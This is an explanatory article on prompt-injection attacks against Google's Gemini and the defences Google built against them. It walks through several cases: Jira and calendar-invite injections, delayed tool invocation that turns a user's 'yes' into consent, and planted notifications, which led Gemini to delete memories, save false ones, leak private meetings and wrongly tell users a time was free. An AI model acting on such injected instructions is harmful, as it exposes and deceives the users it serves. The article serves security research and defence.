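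Even under the old rules, Google paid for some attacks on memory. The security company Tenable (2025) reported on 4 April that an attacker could extract saved information from Gemini, including the user's name and location. Google classified this as an abuse risk the next day and paid a bounty on 10 April.

Google has also paid for reports of memory tampering. In *Google paid me $15,000 for this Prompt Injection bug*, Behi describes receiving $1,337 for altering Gemini's memory through a malicious email, then $15,000 for an attack on Gemini Enterprise, the version for businesses. In the second attack, Behi assigned the victim a task in Jira, a project management service, and hid an instruction in its description. When the victim asked for a summary of their tasks, Gemini deleted every saved memory. The post is undated, but the $15,000 payment probably came under the new rules, because it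 exceeds the old abuse programme's maximum.

That sum is hard to reconcile with the idea that memory has too little effect to matter. But Behi's attack also worked without any reply from the victim, and Google had cited the need for a reply as a reason for its low likelihood rating in the Einstein case. Memory was the only data Behi found that Gemini Enterprise would change without asking for confirmation.

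## Defences since 2025 and how they have held

In June 2025, the same month it sent its statement to Nassi and colleagues, Google published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*. It describes five layers of defence in the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, in addition to training the Gemini 2.5 models to resist injected instructions. Google said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive, and to push attackers towards methods that are easier to spot.

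### Five layers against a delayed attack

Content classifiers are the first layer to act in a delayed attack, when the attacker's text is about to enter the chat context. Google trained these machine learning models to recognise malicious instructions in emails and files, using a catalogue of attacks built with the help of outside researchers in its reward programme. If everything the user asked about looks malicious, Gemini gives no answer. If only some of it does, Gemini leaves that part out and answers from the rest. No other layer removes the delayed instruction itself. If a classifier catches the Einstein document, the context contains no instruction for the user's "yes" to trigger. Google was still rolling the classifiers out in June 2025.

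Google's next layer, which it calls "security thought reinforcement", surrounds the content with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore any hostile instructions. This could keep Gemini from repeating the planted condition in its summary, but it is likely to help less in the second turn, because a model told to do only what the user wants still has to work out what the user meant by "yes". Gemini got this wrong in the Einstein attack.

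Link and image sanitising acts when data is about to leave the account. Gemini does not display images from external addresses. It also checks links with Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious ones with "suspicious link removed". Blocking external images should stop the 2023 image attack if "external" includes addresses under Google's own domains, where Rehberger had hosted his program. Google did not specify whether it does. Sanitising does not protect against false memories, because they stay in the account.

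The post did not cover Gemini Enterprise. That June, the security company Noma reported that an injection could leak data from the product through an image request. SC Media reports that Noma and Google resolved the problem by November 2025, and that Google did not disclose the technical details of the fix.

User confirmation comes just before the tool runs. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it found before asking the user to confirm. The same step would probably have stopped the Einstein attack if it had applied to saving memories. Google wrote only that potentially risky operations "may" trigger a confirmation request, and did not list those operations.

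The fifth layer is a notice to the user after another layer has stopped something. Google's help page for administrators gives two versions, one for a blocked request and one for an answer that leaves some content out. A notice may make the user warier of whoever sent the document, but no notice appears when the other layers miss an attack, so this layer can't interrupt it.

### Testing the new defences

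On 17 August 2025, two months after Google's post, SafeBreach reported to Google a new set of attacks on Gemini's voice assistant on Android phones. The assistant can read out the user's notifications, so anyone able to send the victim a message could put text into the chat context. A voice assistant also suits delayed attacks because it opens the microphone for an answer whenever it asks a question.

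The older form of delayed tool invocation had stopped working. SafeBreach planted an instruction to open a window when the user said "yes" or "thanks", and Gemini refused in every attempt. It did open the window when the user asked directly, or said "yes" after Gemini had just asked whether to open it. SafeBreach inferred that Gemini now reads the user's last message together with its own last output, and calls a powerful tool only if a short "yes" makes sense as an answer to that output.

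A check like this addresses the weakness that delayed invocation exploits. The "yes" in the Einstein attack answered a question about Einstein, so it should no longer authorise a new memory. However, the check can only assess consent from the conversation, which the attacker has already influenced. SafeBreach still obtained consent that the user did not knowingly give.

With that consent, SafeBreach could again control home appliances and stream the victim's video through Zoom. It also got Gemini to save a false name for the user and to schedule a task that would read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. In the team's earlier work, plain delayed invocation had not produced saved memories or scheduled tasks, although Rehberger had used it to write to memory. The new result fits SafeBreach's suspicion that Gemini checks memory writes more strictly, since the tool ran once the user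 appeared to agree.

Some of SafeBreach's attacks needed no tool call after Gemini had read the notifications. In one, Gemini announced a message that the attacker had invented, and said it came from one of the victim's contacts. A consent check can't stop this because there is no further tool call to examine, yet a driver who hears a request that seems to come from their manager may well act on it.

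On 14 November 2025, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the injections and delayed tool calls that SafeBreach reported. SafeBreach's study, published in June 2026, mentions no retest by the company. The classifier acts on the attacker's text before the model uses it, so it is unclear whether Google also repaired the consent check. That repair would matter if a differently worded injection got past the classifier.

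Rehberger returned to Gemini in a talk at an AI security conference on 4 March 2026. According to *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), a summary written from a transcript, he showed a document that made Gemini play a message through a Google Home speaker in a later turn. The summary lists this as a bypass of Google's fix for the attacks by Nassi and colleagues but gives no date for the test, so Rehberger may have run it before the November classifier update. Playing a message is also far less serious than opening a window, and Google may guard the speaker less strictly. Rehberger had reported delayed invocation to Google in November 2023, so the new finding was that it still worked on a home device after a fix, not the technique itself, as the summary suggests.

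The weakness isn't specific to Google's design, since he also showed the technique working on Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Copilot stored a false memory, a flaw Microsoft has since fixed. ChatGPT changed its personality setting, which OpenAI did not class as a security problem.

An audience member asked whether the defence was fundamentally flawed. Rehberger replied that deactivating tools when an injection might be present was a good control and the right direction, and that the bypass was a problem to solve in the platform's architecture. He advised developers to assume that an injection can call any tool unless a specific control prevents it. The talk's abstract, in Thinkst's *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), is more critical of the industry. It says that new AI systems keep reintroducing known kinds of flaw even where simple fixes exist, and that insecure defaults push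 the responsibility onto users.

### How Google updates its defences

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google responds to new attacks. Google learns of them from its own testers, automated attack systems, the reward programme and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a central catalogue. A tool called Simula then generates variants, which Google splits into one set for retraining its classifiers and another for testing them.

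Retraining takes time, so Google also has defences that it can change by editing a configuration. A central policy engine holds the rules for user confirmation, link sanitising and tool chaining. Tool-chaining rules determine which tools may run after which others. One such rule could forbid the assistant from opening external URLs once it has read the user's Workspace data. That would have stopped the leak of meeting titles in the study by Nassi and colleagues, if the rule still applied in the turn when the user said thanks. For an urgent threat, Google can add a "point fix", such as a rule that blocks text matching a particular pattern.

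Google tests a defence by running simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps with the defence on and then off. Gavish writes that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful but gives no success rates, so readers can't tell whether a defence cut successful attacks from 50 per cent to 5 or from 5 to 4. The test attacks are variants of those in the catalogue. Good results would show that a classifier can handle new versions of a known attack, but would be weaker evidence that it can handle a new kind.

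Gavish does not claim that Google has solved the problem, and describes indirect prompt injection as something that needs continuous work.

### When the instruction looks harmless

The security company Miggo found an attack that shows why detection is difficult. Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* describes an invitation with an instruction in its description field. When the user later asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini summarised the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and told the user that the time was free. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the summary in the new event.

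Google already used a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, but the instruction got past it. The instruction was plausible on its own, since people do ask assistants to summarise their meetings and create events. It was an attack because a stranger had written it and would be able to read the result, and neither fact is apparent from the wording.

The attack avoided several other defences. It sent no data out through links or images, so there was nothing in them to sanitise. Gemini both read from and wrote to the calendar, so a rule against one service triggering an unrelated one might not have applied. Evidently, no confirmation prompt alerted the user when Gemini created the event.

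SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported the finding on 19 January, after Google had confirmed and mitigated it. The tests probably date from 2025, when Google was still rolling out its classifiers, because Miggo's example refers to Saturday 19 July, which matches that year's calendar. The current classifiers may well catch this invitation. Miggo concluded more broadly that defences need to track the origin of data as well as its content.

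Nicolas Lidzborski, a Google engineer who works on the security of AI in Workspace, made much the same case at the conference where Rehberger spoke. *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), a summary based on his slides and a transcript, reports his view that filtering is a cat-and-mouse game that defenders can't win. Fixed patterns fail when an attacker encodes the text differently, and classifiers can fail when the attacker rephrases or translates it. A second language model used as a judge can also be misled, because it reads the attacker's text too.

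Lidzborski also pointed out that the same attack can fail nine times and work on the tenth. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65 per cent. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a classifier that recognises one copy of an email will probably recognise the next. Even so, a filter that stops nine attempts in ten offers limited protection against someone who can keep sending invitations.

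He instead proposes putting the limits in ordinary program code outside the model. The software that coordinates Gemini's tools would record how risky the context has become and restrict later tool calls accordingly. Like the confirmation rule Rehberger recommended, this would take earlier turns into account, but it could also block a call instead of asking the user.

The talk's resource page, *Surviving the Perfect Storm* (2026), also lists Conseca, a framework that generates a security policy for each task in a form that a person can check. For a request to summarise a document, the policy might allow Gemini to read the file and nothing else. Accounts of the talk do not make clear how much of this Google has already built into Gemini.

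Lidzborski objected to depending on filtering but still recommended it as one layer, along with hiding invisible text from the model and cleaning up the model's output. Google nevertheless reportedly responded to SafeBreach with a better classifier. That may have been the quickest repair, but Lidzborski expects attackers to get around this kind of defence again.

He was also candid about the calendar attacks, saying that Google had protected the user's data but had overlooked what Gemini could do in the home.

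### What each remedy stops and costs

Detecting malicious text, asking the user to confirm actions, and tracking untrusted data fail in different circumstances, so one defence may still stop a delayed attack that defeats another.

| Remedy | What it can stop | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting malicious text | Injections that resemble known attacks, including those that only change Gemini's answer | Instructions that read like ordinary requests | Constant retraining, and harmless messages left out by mistake |
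| Asking the user | Actions that the user would refuse if they understood them | Actions approved out of habit or by misunderstanding | The user's time and attention |
| Tracking untrusted data | Tool calls that stem from a stranger's text, however it is worded | False statements in an answer that calls no tool | Legitimate tasks blocked or interrupted, and the work of labelling data |

Detection inconveniences users least, and it is the only one of these remedies that helps against SafeBreach's invented messages. It is weakest against attacks like Miggo's, which use a sentence that would be acceptable if it came from the user. A stricter classifier would catch more of these attacks but would also remove more legitimate mail. Google asks users to report suspected mistakes by Gemini but has not published an error rate.

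Asking users to confirm an action works well when the request is specific and rare. Someone who had only asked whether they were free on Saturday would have good reason to refuse a new event containing a summary of their meetings. Lidzborski warned that people check requests carefully at first and then become "approval bots". SafeBreach's results strengthen the case for having the application ask for confirmation outside the conversation.

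Tracking suits delayed invocation best because it doesn't depend on the instruction's wording or the length of the delay. It is hard to apply because people often want an assistant to act on what a stranger wrote. If a user asks Gemini to find the time a plumber proposed by email and add it to the calendar, the new event comes from untrusted data but is also what the user asked for. Blocking every such call would make the assistant nearly useless for email, but allowing them all would let Miggo's attack through.

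Tracking therefore works best for deciding when to ask the user, as in the system Zhong and colleagues built. Google would still need classifiers to catch misleading answers and to reduce the number of attacks that reach the other defences.

### Giving the assistant less authority

Google has since added a different kind of limit to Workspace Studio, its tool for building automated tasks called flows. Quinney (2026) describes it in an August post, *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*. Each flow gets its own identity with only the permissions its task requires, instead of its owner's full access. A flow that sends email through Gmail can't open Drive, so an injection can't make it fetch a file from there, in that turn or any later one. The attacker could still misuse Gmail. Administrators can require the owner's approval before a flow sends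 anything outside the organisation. Another classifier compares the flow's prompt, context and output, and halts the flow if it seems to have departed from its task.

This directly addresses the confused deputy problem, but it suits a workflow with one fixed task better than a general assistant. People value Gemini partly because it can move between their mail, files and calendar in a single conversation, which requires broad permissions.

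Google's newer personal agent, Gemini Spark, goes further in that direction, with connections to Gmail, Calendar, Drive and other Google apps. When Google announced it in May 2026, the best explanation Willison (2026) could find of how it would handle prompt injection was a post for business customers. According to the post, each task would run on a fresh, isolated virtual machine, the agent would never see the user's credentials, and its traffic would pass through a gateway that enforces rules against data loss. The gateway could stop some leaks, and the isolation should keep one session's data out of another, but neither would prevent a malicious email from making the agent misuse the access it has been given during a task.
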